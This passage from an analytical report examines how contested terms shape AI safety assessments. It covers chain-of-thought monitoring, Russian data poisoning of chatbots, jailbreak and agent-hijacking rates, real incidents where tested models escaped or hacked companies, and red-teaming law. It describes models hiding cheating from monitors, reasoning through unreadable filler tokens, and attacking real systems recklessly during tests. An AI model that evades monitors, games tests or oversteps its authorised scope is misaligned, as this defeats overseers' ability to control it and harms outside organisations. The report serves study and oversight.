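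Their best evidence comes from models they trained on maze problems together with the steps of a standard search algorithm, so that a program could check every step. Correct steps were only loosely correlated with correct solutions. They then trained other models with each maze's steps replaced by those of a different maze, and accuracy stayed high. The steps evidently helped for some reason other than being a valid route to the solution. However, these were special-purpose models, and a general LLM that has learned from human writing may use its steps differently.

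In another study by the same group, people who saw a model's intermediate text or a summary of it became more likely to accept the model's wrong answers. This is good evidence that the text can mislead users, but weaker evidence that the name does, because the study varied what people saw and not what the text was called. A company that renamed the text "intermediate tokens" but kept showing it might mislead just as many people.

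### The case for monitoring

Korbak and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute, accept that chains of thought are incomplete but still want to use them for monitoring. In this kind of monitoring, an automated system reads the text and flags signs of misbehaviour.

1. A model of the usual design can carry out only a limited number of steps in sequence before it produces a token. Longer reasoning has to pass through the text.
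2. Current models mostly write this text in language that people can understand, because they learned from human writing.
3. Many of the most serious harms, such as secretly copying a model's weights to another computer, would probably require long reasoning.
4. A monitor that reads the text therefore has a chance of catching the plan before the model acts.

The way models are trained also gives some reason for optimism about monitoring. Developers reward a model for its final answers, so it learns to make these look good. If they do not reward or penalize the chain of thought, the model is less likely to learn to keep incriminating material out of it. Korbak and colleagues warn that this could change if developers reward harmless-looking text, and that a model could do some of its harmful reasoning without writing it down. They conclude that monitoring is a useful extra layer of protection,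 but that finding nothing suspicious is not strong evidence of safety.

*Beyond Semantics* (2025) warns against relying on chain-of-thought tokens in safety-critical work without better evidence that they correspond to a model's internal computations. But a monitor can work without an exact correspondence. If a model writes "Let's hack" before most of its attempts to cheat and rarely at other times, the phrase is a useful warning even if it does not accurately describe anything inside the model.

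### Words and facts

Some of these disagreements disappear when people replace the disputed word with a longer phrase. Barez and colleagues count completeness as part of faithfulness, while Zaman and Srivastava treat it as a separate property. Both could accept that a text influenced an answer but did not mention the professor. Korbak and colleagues put "think" in quotation marks in their abstract and compare the text to a model's internal numerical states. They could write "text produced before the answer" throughout without changing their argument.

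Researchers call a chain of thought monitorable if a monitor can use it to predict what the model will do. Whether chains of thought are monitorable, and will remain so, is a factual question. The AI Security Institute's *The monitorability of frontier AI systems* (2026) defines monitorability more broadly, as how well people can tell what a system is doing from its actions, outputs and other evidence.

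Recent evidence on whether monitoring will keep working is mostly discouraging. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* gave a reason for confidence, since a model that cannot control its text should find it hard to hide anything there. But in July, *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* reported that frontier models could use meaningless filler tokens to do extra computation that affected their answers. A monitor cannot interpret the filler, so reasoning can pass through the text without being readable, which undermines the second premise of the argument for monitoring.

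The first premise is also in doubt. In September, safety researchers said that GPT-6 Astra did less of its reasoning in visible text (Constantin, 2026, *Astra appears to think without showing its work*). Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had co-written the 2025 paper with Korbak that asked developers to report such changes. In November, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Pachocki, Korbak and others, found that better initial training and some design changes improve a model's ability to reason without a chain of thought. It also found that reinforcement learning and training on model-written data can increase a model's control over the text of that reasoning. They expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor in this way. On 2 December, the AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported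 that the institute's pre-release tests pointed in the same direction.

Developers may be able to reverse some of the damage. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, reward a model when its chain of thought makes its output easier to predict. In slightly simplified notation, the reward is

*r* = (1/*L*) ln [ *p*(*o* | *x*, *z*) ÷ average of *p*(*o* | *x*, *zₖ*) ],

where *x* is the prompt, *z* the chain of thought, *o* the output and *L* its length in tokens. The average covers all the chains of thought that the model wrote for that prompt. If an output has probability 0.8 after its own text and 0.4 on average, the logarithm is about 0.69. If it is equally likely after any of the texts, the reward is zero, because the text told the reader nothing about what was coming.

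Anwar and colleagues tested this training on a model that had learned to cheat on coding tests while hiding it from a monitor. The monitor caught 1.4% of the cheating solutions before the training and 37.4% after it, while false alarms rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%. Training the model only to write more raised detection to 3.9%. The monitor still missed most of the cheating, and the researchers acknowledge that no training objective can guarantee that a model won't learn to hide its reasoning selectively. The experiment shows that how much a chain of thought reveals to a monitor depends partly on how the model was trained, so debating whether chains of thought are really reasoning cannot settle how useful they will be.

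### What a regulator gets

Under the EU's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, evaluation teams should be able to see a model's chains-of-thought, activations (its internal numerical states) and other raw outputs "as appropriate". Developers who sign must consider the security risks of such access and protect against them, so the same provision covers both the safety and security senses of the term. After a model's release, independent external evaluators should get free access to its chains of thought "if available", unless the model counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, one already assessed.

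This access is for evaluators, while the EU's AI Office, which supervises these developers, gets a report with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation and can ask for more. The code does not specify whether these samples must include the chains of thought. Its glossary does not define "chain of thought" either, so a developer and an official could understand the term differently.

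| What the developer supplies | What an evaluator can do with it | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| The full text produced before the answer | Look for signs of cheating, and test whether changing the text changes the answer | It may omit what drove the answer |
| A summary of that text | Get a quick idea of the steps | The summary may leave out the incriminating part |
| An explanation that the model writes afterwards | Check whether the stated reasons would justify the answer | The model may have used a different method |
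| Internal states from a latent chain-of-thought model | Analyse them with specialised tools | Nobody can simply read them |

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) points out that outsiders cannot reproduce a developer's faithfulness or monitorability scores without the text itself, so a summary would not be enough to do this. It also recommends giving qualified outsiders details of a model's design so they can check whether the model still needs the text for complex reasoning. Otherwise "if available" could become a large exception, because a developer that switched to latent reasoning could truthfully tell evaluators that it had no text to give them. In *Suspicious Minds*, Winter (2026) argues that developers should not be able to gain capability by giving up scrutiny in this way.

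The code appears to treat chains of thought as potentially unreliable explanations. It lists "unfaithful chain-of-thought traces" among the undesirable tendencies developers can try to prevent by filtering training data. It also mentions reasoning traces that are "representative of the model's 'inner workings'" as one way to make an evaluation more trustworthy, which implies that some traces are not representative. No regulator is known to have made a wrong decision because it misread the term.

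Even an official who gets the full text cannot rely on it to show everything that influenced the model, because chains of thought often omit such factors. Suppose a bank's model refuses a loan and its chain of thought mentions only the applicant's income. If the official suspects that the applicant's postcode also counted against them, the text cannot rule this out. The official would learn more by submitting the same application several times with different postcodes and comparing the decisions.

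## Threat assessments

A threat assessment is a judgement about who or what could do harm, how, and how badly. Four assessments from 2025 and 2026 depended on words that mean different things to different communities. A word distorted one of these assessments only if somebody misread it and the misreading changed a finding or decision.

### Pravda and the chatbots

The Pravda network is a group of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers. According to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*, it published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024. DW cites figures from NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, that put some Pravda pages at about 1,000 visitors a month and the state broadcaster RT at more than 14.4 million visits. Because so few people read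 some of the sites, analysts suspected that the network was publishing for machines. NewsGuard called the tactic "LLM grooming", which means publishing falsehoods in the hope that they will enter language models' training data or the search engines that chatbots consult.

In March 2025 NewsGuard published an audit of ten chatbots, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Claude. NewsGuard put 15 false claims spread by the network to each chatbot in three ways, for a total of 450 answers. The chatbots repeated the propaganda 33.5% of the time, according to AIN's *ChatGPT, Grok, Gemini and other chatbots spread Russian propaganda* (2025).

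*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025), a study in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*, reported a much lower figure. The researchers asked ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Copilot and Grok-2 13 yes-or-no questions. Five questions came from NewsGuard's report, three were about well-known claims that the press had widely debunked, and five copied obscure details from Pravda stories. The researchers used four instances of each chatbot in Manchester and four in Bern, and collected 416 answers. Of these, 21 (5%) supported a false claim. Thirty-four (8%) linked to a Pravda site, and four of those used the link to support a falsehood.

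Neither figure measures how often ordinary users encounter Russian propaganda, because the researchers chose the questions in both audits. Alyukov and colleagues criticize NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of prompts, using some meant to get past safety filters, and counting answers in which a chatbot had flagged the claim as disinformation. They asked plain yes-or-no questions themselves, which give a chatbot little encouragement to endorse a false claim. Their 5% also leaves out some poor answers. Of the 30 answers that linked to Pravda without endorsing its claim, about a third treated the site as one source among "conflicting reports", and only one explicitly identified it as a source of disinformation. Both audits tested chatbots from early 2025, and the companies have since replaced the models behind them.

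Alyukov and colleagues think the false answers came from data voids, which are topics with few good sources. All 34 links appeared in answers to NewsGuard's questions or the obscure ones, and none in answers to the three broad questions. A chatbot that looks up whether NATO forces are fighting in Ukraine will find plenty of reliable reporting, but it may find only Pravda when it looks up whether the Pentagon supervises 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia.

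The inference from this pattern to "not grooming" is less secure. Alyukov and colleagues assume that successful grooming would show up in answers to all kinds of questions, but a campaign that floods the web with falsehoods should succeed first where nothing competes with them. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) describes grooming as an attempt to target data voids, and Riddle, an online journal about Russia, argues that the two studies do not contradict each other. Alyukov and colleagues answer that Pravda translates pro-Kremlin material in bulk, whether or not Western media have covered the subject, and so does not seem to target gaps. That is a fair point about intention, but a network that publishes millions of articles will still fill many gaps by accident.

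The word "manipulation" is also ambiguous in the study's subtitle, which attributes the chatbots' references to "information gaps, not manipulation". Alyukov and colleagues mean that the network had not succeeded in corrupting the chatbots. An analyst who uses the EU's definition of FIMI would call the network manipulative because of its coordinated behaviour, even if no chatbot had ever cited it. The analyst could read the subtitle as saying that the network's behaviour was not manipulative, which the researchers never examined.

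A diplomat considering sanctions needs to know whether anyone meant to influence the chatbots, while an engineer trying to stop the false answers needs to know how the claims got in. The developer may have trained the model on web pages that included Pravda articles, in which case the claim is in the weights. If somebody planted the articles to influence the model, security researchers call it data poisoning. Or the chatbot may have searched the web after the user asked, found a Pravda page and added it to its prompt. A data void makes a false answer more likely by either route, because the model has nothing better to rely on.

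The remedies differ accordingly. The checks and the last column below are inferences from how chatbots work.

| Cause | How to check | Remedy | What would not help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned training data | Ask again with web search switched off | Filter the data and retrain the model | Blocking Pravda in search |
| Search finds a propaganda site | See whether the answer draws on the site | Block, demote or label the site | Cleaning the training data |
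| Few good sources exist | Search for the subject by hand | Publish reliable reporting, and warn users that sources are poor | Blocking one bad site, if another takes its place |

The causes can also combine. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* found that Wikipedia contributors had been citing Pravda sites. Developers train models on Wikipedia, so a claim from a Pravda site could reach the training data even if a developer had excluded every Pravda domain.

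NewsGuard's account of grooming covered both training data and search, but some people who repeated it mentioned only training data. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) did so in its headline. The Alliance for Securing Democracy, a policy programme at the German Marshall Fund, wrote that Pravda's content is "incorporated into the training data of major AI chatbots". NewsGuard's audit could not have established that the content was in training data, because it recorded chatbots' answers and several of those chatbots search the web.

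These published summaries are documentary evidence, the strongest grade, that an assessment changed as people passed it on. A policy maker who relied on them might press developers to clean their training data, even though blocking a few sites in search would have prevented more of the false answers. No such decision is known, so any effect on policy is only suspected.

### What a jailbreak rate measures

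An accurate jailbreak success rate can still mislead people who take it as a measure of security in general. In autumn 2025 CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American ones. When testers used publicly known jailbreaks, the DeepSeek models complied with more than 90% of harmful requests and the American models with about 10%, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*.

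The rate is the share of harmful requests, each made with a jailbreak attached, that a model fulfilled. It is a reasonable way to compare how well models' refusals withstand the same attacks, but it does not measure whether the instructions would have worked or account for repeated attempts. If a model complies one time in ten and each attempt is independent, an attacker who tries 20 times has about an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of succeeding at least once. With that many attempts, the gap between the Chinese and American models nearly disappears.

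The comparison may also have favoured the American models. TechRepublic reports that CAISI ran the models' weights itself instead of using the vendors' services, but this cannot be true of GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4, because OpenAI and Anthropic do not release their weights. CAISI must have tested those two through the companies' services, which may have applied extra filters. The result applies directly to a company that plans to download DeepSeek and run it without added protection, but it does not account for any filters in DeepSeek's own app.

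CAISI also tested agent hijacking, a form of prompt injection in which someone plants instructions where an AI agent will find them. NIST reports that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than leading American models to follow such instructions. This ratio doesn't show the absolute rates, which would matter to a buyer and could be 1% and 12% or 5% and 60%. In a simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole login details. On a third set of questions, about politically sensitive subjects, DeepSeek models gave four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" answers as American ones, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025).

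Each result concerns a different victim. Jailbreaks mostly endanger third parties, such as the target of a user who wants to write malware. Hijacking an agent endangers the person it works for, and political bias affects whoever reads the answers. A hospital that wants a model to sort letters from patients should worry mainly about hijacking, because strangers write the letters. Britain's NCSC has warned that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, so the hospital should also limit what the model can do. A newspaper that wants a model to summarise Chinese politics has more reason to look at the result on political bias.

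One reaction that Axios quoted conflated the results, describing Chinese models as "easier to subvert" and more likely to push the Communist Party's narratives. These two faults can counteract each other, because political censorship in a chatbot is itself a guardrail. A model that is easy to jailbreak may help a user in Shanghai who wants to read about a banned subject.

In January 2025, the security company Promptfoo tested DeepSeek's political censorship with 1,156 questions and also reported that the model was easy to jailbreak. The Washington Times (2025) defined jailbreaking as "a computer process of removing software restrictions", which describes jailbreaking a phone. A reader could reasonably suppose that Promptfoo had altered the program, but a chatbot jailbreak usually involves only typing. The phrase "easier to hack" in TechRepublic's headline is similarly misleading, because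 a successful jailbreak does not require breaking into a computer.

*Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, confuses two kinds of access. It argues that DeepSeek is particularly vulnerable to jailbreaking because anyone can download the model and alter its safety mechanisms. But someone who can retrain the model to remove its refusals doesn't need a jailbreak. The same is true of gpt-oss, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights that was among the American models in CAISI's comparison. Openness does make it impossible for developers to correct copies that people have already downloaded, a point the research group FAR.AI makes about a newer DeepSeek model in *Security Stress Test*.

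*Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers*, a report by the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike, links weaknesses in code written by DeepSeek to politically sensitive words in the request. CrowdStrike contrasts this with earlier research, which had mostly looked at either jailbreaks or pro-government answers. Testers who kept politics and code strictly separate would probably have missed this link, which is an argument for testing political bias and security together.

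CAISI reported its results separately, so it does not seem to have confused them. The press reports are documentary evidence of loose wording. Any claim that this wording changed a decision rests on inference, the weakest grade of evidence, and officials had other reasons to avoid DeepSeek, such as the storage of users' data in China.

### Persuasion as a tracked risk

The Preparedness Framework is OpenAI's policy for severe risks from new models. Under the first version, from 2023, OpenAI tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks, weapons and model autonomy. In April 2025 it removed persuasion from the framework, choosing instead to rely on rules for its models and users, including limits on political campaigning, and on investigations of influence operations that used its products.

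Five months later, Google DeepMind (2025) instead added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its framework. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* explains that such thresholds mark capability levels at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company takes extra precautions. The April 2026 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* still includes the threshold, in the same chapter as cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

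OpenAI and DeepMind were describing slightly different dangers, although they appear to disagree about whether a single danger is small or large. OpenAI's old category covered how well a model could convince people to change their beliefs or act on them, so an honest and effective argument would raise the score. DeepMind's threshold concerns models that somebody could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes situations. A chatbot that talks people out of conspiracy theories would score well on OpenAI's old scale, but it would be odd to cite that score as evidence of harmful manipulation.

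Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) blurred the difference. It described Google's new "persuasiveness" category as covering models so persuasive that they could change users' beliefs. That description alone would fit any chatbot that has changed a user's mind, but the article also quoted DeepMind's definition, so an attentive reader could correct the mistake.

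Replacing the disputed word with a longer phrase shows how much disagreement remains. Both companies might well agree that a malicious user could cause severe harm by using a model to shift many people's beliefs. However, OpenAI's 2025 framework tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A campaign that slowly turned voters against each other would be hard to measure and hard to express as a number of deaths, so OpenAI could leave it out without considering it trivial.

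The companies also look in different places. OpenAI's investigators look for accounts that behave like an influence operation, much as FIMI analysts do. DeepMind tests what the model can do to a person in conversation, though Google DeepMind (2026) still calls its threshold "exploratory". OpenAI's investigators might overlook a fraudster who patiently manipulates one pensioner, and DeepMind's test was not designed to detect a network of fake accounts.

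OpenAI's change was a real decision about a threat, but nothing suggests that anyone at OpenAI misread the word "persuasion", so the case does not meet the test for distortion. The companies disagree partly about which risk they are naming and partly about which risks a catastrophe framework should cover. There is little evidence that they disagree about how large the risk is.

### The test intrusions of 2026

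In 2026 several developers discovered that their models had entered real organisations' computer systems during tests of the models' hacking skills. Newspapers reported these incidents as a series, but only some of them involved a barrier for the model to break.

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had found a previously unknown flaw in an isolated test environment, used it to get out, and entered the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The phrase "broke out" in *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) is therefore accurate.

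Anthropic, Meta and Google then disclosed incidents in tests built or run by an outside company, Irregular. The test environments should have been closed to the internet, but a mistake had left them open. The models had been looking for a piece of hidden information in a fictional company's systems and went on to real ones. Britain's AI Security Institute, by contrast, intentionally allowed internet access in its tests, and some agents then took unapproved harmful actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) distinguishes this case from the misconfigured tests.

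Much of the press coverage was less careful. The Straits Times ran a Reuters story under the headline *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026), though a Google executive explained in the story that the model had thought the websites were part of its test. Moon (2026) attributed the incident to a misconfiguration in the summary below the headline *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*. In *Meta says its AI model hacked another company*, Ortutay (2026) wrote for the Associated Press that Meta's model had gone online "on its own", then quoted Meta's statement that a misconfiguration had allowed it to. The security vendor Aviatrix wrote in a threat report that the model "escaped its testing sandbox". Irregular had told Reuters that the Meta incident was not a "sandbox escape", as The News reported.

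"Hack" is a better word for these incidents because the models did gain unauthorised access, but it doesn't explain how they got onto the internet. Each description also implies a different fix.

| Description | Incidents it fits | What a defender should fix |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout | OpenAI's | The flaw that let the models out, and the strength of the barrier |
| Misconfiguration | Anthropic's, Meta's and Google's | Checks that the environment is closed before a test begins |
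| Hack | Every case in which a model entered an organisation's systems | Weaknesses in the systems that the model entered |
| Misalignment | Anthropic's, according to its September assessment | The model's training, and tests of how it behaves when other safeguards fail |

A security team that heard only of a "breakout" at Google might spend months strengthening a barrier that had not been in place. McKerchar, of the security company Sophos, draws a more useful lesson in *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*, which describes the OpenAI incident as more about containment than about an attacker and finds the same lessons in Anthropic's incident.

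The loose wording reached at least one official. In a letter, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) states that Meta's model "gained unauthorized internet access" and asks whether the company's containment was adequate. But the office also mentions the misconfiguration and asks about monitoring and who had authorised reduced guardrails. Those questions would be sensible however the incident was described, so better wording probably would not have changed the letter much.

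Anthropic's own account of the incidents changed more. In July, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic judged them closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The prompts stated that Claude was in a simulation with no internet access. Claude's chain of thought repeatedly described the real systems as simulated, and Anthropic concluded that Claude had believed they were.

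In September, Anthropic withdrew that judgement in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which also added a fourth incident that the first search had missed. The company admitted that in July it had taken the model's statements as proof of the model's beliefs, which had made it too confident in its conclusions. It now found that the models showed biased reasoning, which means interpreting evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on, and recklessness, which means being willing to do harm to finish a task.

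The main evidence came from experiments in which researchers restarted Claude Mythos 5 partway through an incident and changed what it could see. If the model had attacked only because it thought its targets were simulated, signs that they were real should have stopped it. Clearer signs made it more likely to acknowledge possible harm but hardly changed its actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of the model that were shown individual results from the incident, without the preceding history, were much more likely to recognise a real system.

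Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that its target was a real company, which shared its name with the fictional target, but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. A tester could therefore reduce this risk by stating which systems are in scope. This would probably help less with Mythos 5, which continued despite hints that its targets were real.

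Treating the chain of thought as an honest account of belief can also weaken a defence. Anthropic ran its new monitors for sabotage and recklessness on records of the incidents. The monitors that rely on the chain of thought missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model's reasoning led them to treat the situation as having no real stakes. Other monitors, which block dangerous actions as they happen, caught the behaviour reliably. In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic cautions that the simulation results may not carry over to the real world.

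The July account is still useful. Anthropic still thinks the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated, and in July it had already criticised the lengths to which Mythos 5 went and promised more training. Both failures occurred, but the two accounts give them different weight. A company that read only the July account might have closed the connection and left the model unchanged.

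The September assessment is a published correction, which is the strongest grade of evidence that an assessment was wrong. It is less clear that vocabulary caused the error. Anthropic's researchers knew that a chain of thought can be unfaithful, and they attribute the error partly to wanting to disclose the incidents quickly. The familiar word "thought" may have made the mistake easier to make, but the company does not mention it as a cause.

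There may also have been a misunderstanding before the tests began. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) cites an unnamed source who said that the AI companies and Irregular had not fully agreed on test procedures and safeguards, and that each side's expectations were partly ambiguous. In its July post, Anthropic likewise blames the open connection on a "misunderstanding" with its partner. Neither account identifies a term that anyone misread, and the cause could just as easily have been a setting that each side thought the other had checked. If the two sides did attach different meanings to a term such as "isolated" or "simulation", this would be the most serious case of conflicting terminology on record, with real companies among its victims.

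## Laws and official codes

A law can define a word for everyone who has to obey it. People in different professions can still read a short definition differently, but a statute at least leaves a record of what its drafters meant. American officials adopted the term "red-teaming" and defined it very broadly. EU drafters preferred other words, and in one case explained why.

### Red-teaming in an executive order

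President Biden's order on AI, *Executive Order 14110* (October 2023), defined "AI red-teaming" as structured testing to find "flaws and vulnerabilities" in an AI system. The order's examples of these included harmful or discriminatory outputs, unforeseen behaviour and risks from misuse.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, a US policy organisation, pointed out that most traditional definitions of red teaming, including one from NIST, centre on imitating an attacker trying to get past an organisation's defences. The order's definition went beyond security. It said that red teams would "most often" use adversarial methods, which implies that they did not have to. It also stretched the security engineer's word "vulnerability" to include discriminatory outputs, even if no attacker was involved.

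Suppose a company ran its hiring model on ten thousand ordinary applications and counted how often it marked women down. This would probably have qualified as AI red-teaming under the order, because it is structured testing that looks for a flaw, but a bank's security team would not call it red-teaming.

The order's reporting requirement was much narrower than its definition of red-teaming. Until NIST had written guidelines, companies developing the most powerful models had to report the results of any red-teaming they had done on biological weapons, finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, influencing real or virtual events, and self-replication. They did not have to report tests for bias, and a company that had run no tests on the listed subjects had no results to report. An official who knew only the definition could therefore have expected the government to receive bias audits,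 which no company had to send.

The order did not specify how long a red team should work, whether its members should be independent of the developer, or what result would be good enough. Testing could cover an AI "system", but the order did not say how much of the surrounding software had to be included. It described red-teaming as often done in collaboration with developers, which did not exclude outsiders who test without permission but gave them no legal protection.

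NIST began to fill some of these gaps. Its July 2024 guidance on generative AI described red-teaming as a developing practice and distinguished between exercises by experts, members of the public and a mixture of the two. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required regular reporting. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the rule was final, so the definition was not in use long enough to show how companies and officials would interpret it.

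President Trump signed a later order, *Executive Order 14409*, on AI innovation and security, in June 2026. It sets out a voluntary framework for companies. The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, writes in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that companies that join the framework may face "more probing questions" about their red-teaming results. Those questions will be easier to answer if both sides first establish what the tests were.

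### Adversarial testing and risk modelling in the EU

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, to evaluate their models. The evaluation must include conducting and documenting "adversarial testing" to identify and reduce systemic risks. The Act does not define adversarial testing, but an annex on the documents that providers must keep gives red teaming as an example.

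This wording avoids the argument about whether red teaming needs an opponent, because "adversarial" more or less implies one. The hiring test with ordinary applications would not count as adversarial testing, though it could still be part of the wider evaluation. The article can still cover bias, because the Act's definition of systemic risk includes effects on fundamental rights. Testers could therefore use hostile prompts to look for large-scale discrimination.

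A provider could replay a fixed set of known jailbreaks and call this adversarial testing, while a security engineer might expect a team that changes its methods when the first ones fail. The EU AI Act requires evaluation to reflect the state of the art. The EU's AI Office could use that requirement to object to a very limited test, but it doesn't specify in advance how much testing is enough.

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* requires providers who sign it to work out, step by step, how a model could lead to a serious harm. Many AI researchers call this "threat modelling". The Code uses "risk modelling" instead, and its glossary explains that "threat modelling" has a specific meaning in cybersecurity.

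The code asks for risk modelling rather than threat models. To a security team, a threat model starts with an attacker, so a team asked for one might have listed only the criminals and foreign agencies that could steal the model's weights. It could have left out a model that deceives its developer, or one that gives dangerous advice to people who trust it. Risk modelling can include all of these. It still covers attackers, since the code suggests that providers check training data for signs of poisoning or tampering when they gather information about a risk.

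Here the drafters saw a likely misreading and wrote it down, which is rare. This is good evidence that people who knew both fields thought the confusion was real, but nobody has tried the other wording, so we can't tell how much harm the change prevented. A small drawback is that AI developers still use "threat model" in their own reports, so an official now has to recognise that a company's threat model may be the risk model the code requires. Having two terms for the same thing still seems better than having one term with two meanings, because an official who can't find the expected heading will probably ask about it.

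The code's second protection against ambiguous words is that signatories agree to interpret all its commitments in light of the aim of assessing and reducing systemic risk. If a term is unclear, a company is not supposed to pick whichever meaning gives it the least work. This kind of rule makes the code harder to evade, but it also makes it harder to predict how the code will be applied, since a company and the AI Office may disagree about what the aim requires.

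### A copyright exemption for AI research

Copyright law offers the clearest chance to see whether vocabulary changed a legal outcome. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 generally prohibits circumventing a technological measure that controls access to a copyrighted work. The Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions every three years, on the recommendation of the Register of Copyrights, according to the Library of Congress' *Exemption to Prohibition on Circumvention of Copyright Protection Systems* (2024). Applicants must show that the ban is more likely than not to hinder lawful uses over the next three years.

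One existing exemption protects people who circumvent such measures to look in good faith for a "security flaw or vulnerability". A researcher testing whether a system discriminated against black applicants could not be sure that the exemption covered her.

In 2023 Jonathan Weiss petitioned for a new exemption for research into bias in generative AI. Several organisations supported the exemption and asked for it to be broader. One was the Hacking Policy Council, a group of industry experts that promotes better legal conditions for good-faith security research. The council wanted the exemption to cover AI "alignment" research, which it defined as research into a wide range of harmful outputs, such as sexual imagery and copyright infringement. AI safety researchers more often use "alignment" to refer to a system's goals.

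A group of academics supported the exemption but proposed replacing "alignment" with "trustworthiness", which they considered more common and more broadly defined, and the council agreed. In Hacking Policy Council and Joint Academic Researchers' *Ex Parte Meeting Concerning Class 4* (2024), a memorandum of a meeting with the Copyright Office, the two groups noted that NIST and an international standard also used "trustworthiness". They defined the research they had in mind as good-faith testing for "bias, discrimination, infringement, or harmful outputs".

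Other officials saw the same gap in the law. The Justice Department wrote in April 2024 that the security exemption might not cover research outside security concerns, and recommended including work on bias and other harmful outputs. Senator Mark Warner suggested in May that the exemption should cover "both security and safety flaws", with bias included under safety. The opponents included organisations that license the copy protection on DVDs and Blu-ray discs. They worried that an exemption for any device that runs an AI system could extend to disc players, because manufacturers were adding AI to the players.

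In October 2024 the Register recommended refusing the request, and the Librarian followed her advice. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) gives her reasons. She thought the research was valuable and probably lawful under copyright law. She narrowed the request to services that companies run on their own computers, such as ChatGPT, because the evidence concerned those.

1. An exemption can help only if section 1201 is what stands in the researchers' way.
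2. What stands in their way is mostly the companies' control of their own services. A company can suspend an account, limit its use or change the model, whatever section 1201 provides.
3. The researchers' methods probably do not breach section 1201 in the first place.
4. The record contained no specific example of research that somebody had abandoned because of section 1201.

The second reason rests on examples that the applicants supplied. One study of jailbreaks left the Chinese chatbot Ernie out of its main experiment because repeated attempts led to suspended accounts. The image service Midjourney banned a researcher who had shown that it would reproduce copyrighted images. He opened two more accounts and lost those too, but still finished the project. An exemption from section 1201 would not have given the researchers an account in either case.

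For the third reason, the Register considered each barrier separately. Someone who opens a new account after a ban is using valid login details, and most courts have held that using valid login details is not circumvention, even without permission. Software that waits before sending another request is complying with the rate limit. A guardrail, unlike a password, doesn't require users to supply particular information before they can use the service. The Register noted that a "near infinite variety" of prompts would pass the filters.

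She also wrote that jailbreak prompts were "not analogous" to the jailbreaking of phones and other devices in earlier rulemakings. The service processes them like any other prompt, and if the company objects, the consequences come from its terms of service. On the record before her, jailbreak prompts alone were therefore unlikely to breach section 1201.

#### Whether the words mattered

The refusal is a good case for the test of distortion because it was a definite decision that involved disputed terms. There is little sign that anybody misread the terms. The Register accepted "trustworthiness" as a category, even though opponents complained that it had no limits. One study had tried jailbreaks on 13 forbidden subjects, from hate speech to financial advice, and its methods hardly varied with the subject. The Register took this as a reason to consider such research together. She also distinguished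 the two meanings of "jailbreak".

The word "security" was more likely to affect the result. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which the Register must consult, asked her to interpret the existing exemption so that a biased output could count as a "security flaw or vulnerability". *Executive Order 14110* had used "vulnerabilities" in a similar way. She declined NTIA's request because nobody had applied to expand the exemption as the procedure required, and because she doubted there was enough evidence. She did not base her decision on a difference between bias and security. The exemption also applies only to devices the researcher has lawfully acquired, or to systems whose owner or operator has agreed to the research.

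That last condition is the strongest reason to think that better vocabulary would not have changed much. Even if the exemption had covered "security, safety or bias" from the beginning, a researcher whom Midjourney had banned would still have lacked Midjourney's permission. The applicants had copied the condition into their own proposal as a safeguard. The Register pointed out that it would have defeated the purpose, because a researcher who already has the company's authorisation doesn't need the exemption. This drafting problem came from applying the rules for testing one's own device to somebody else's service.

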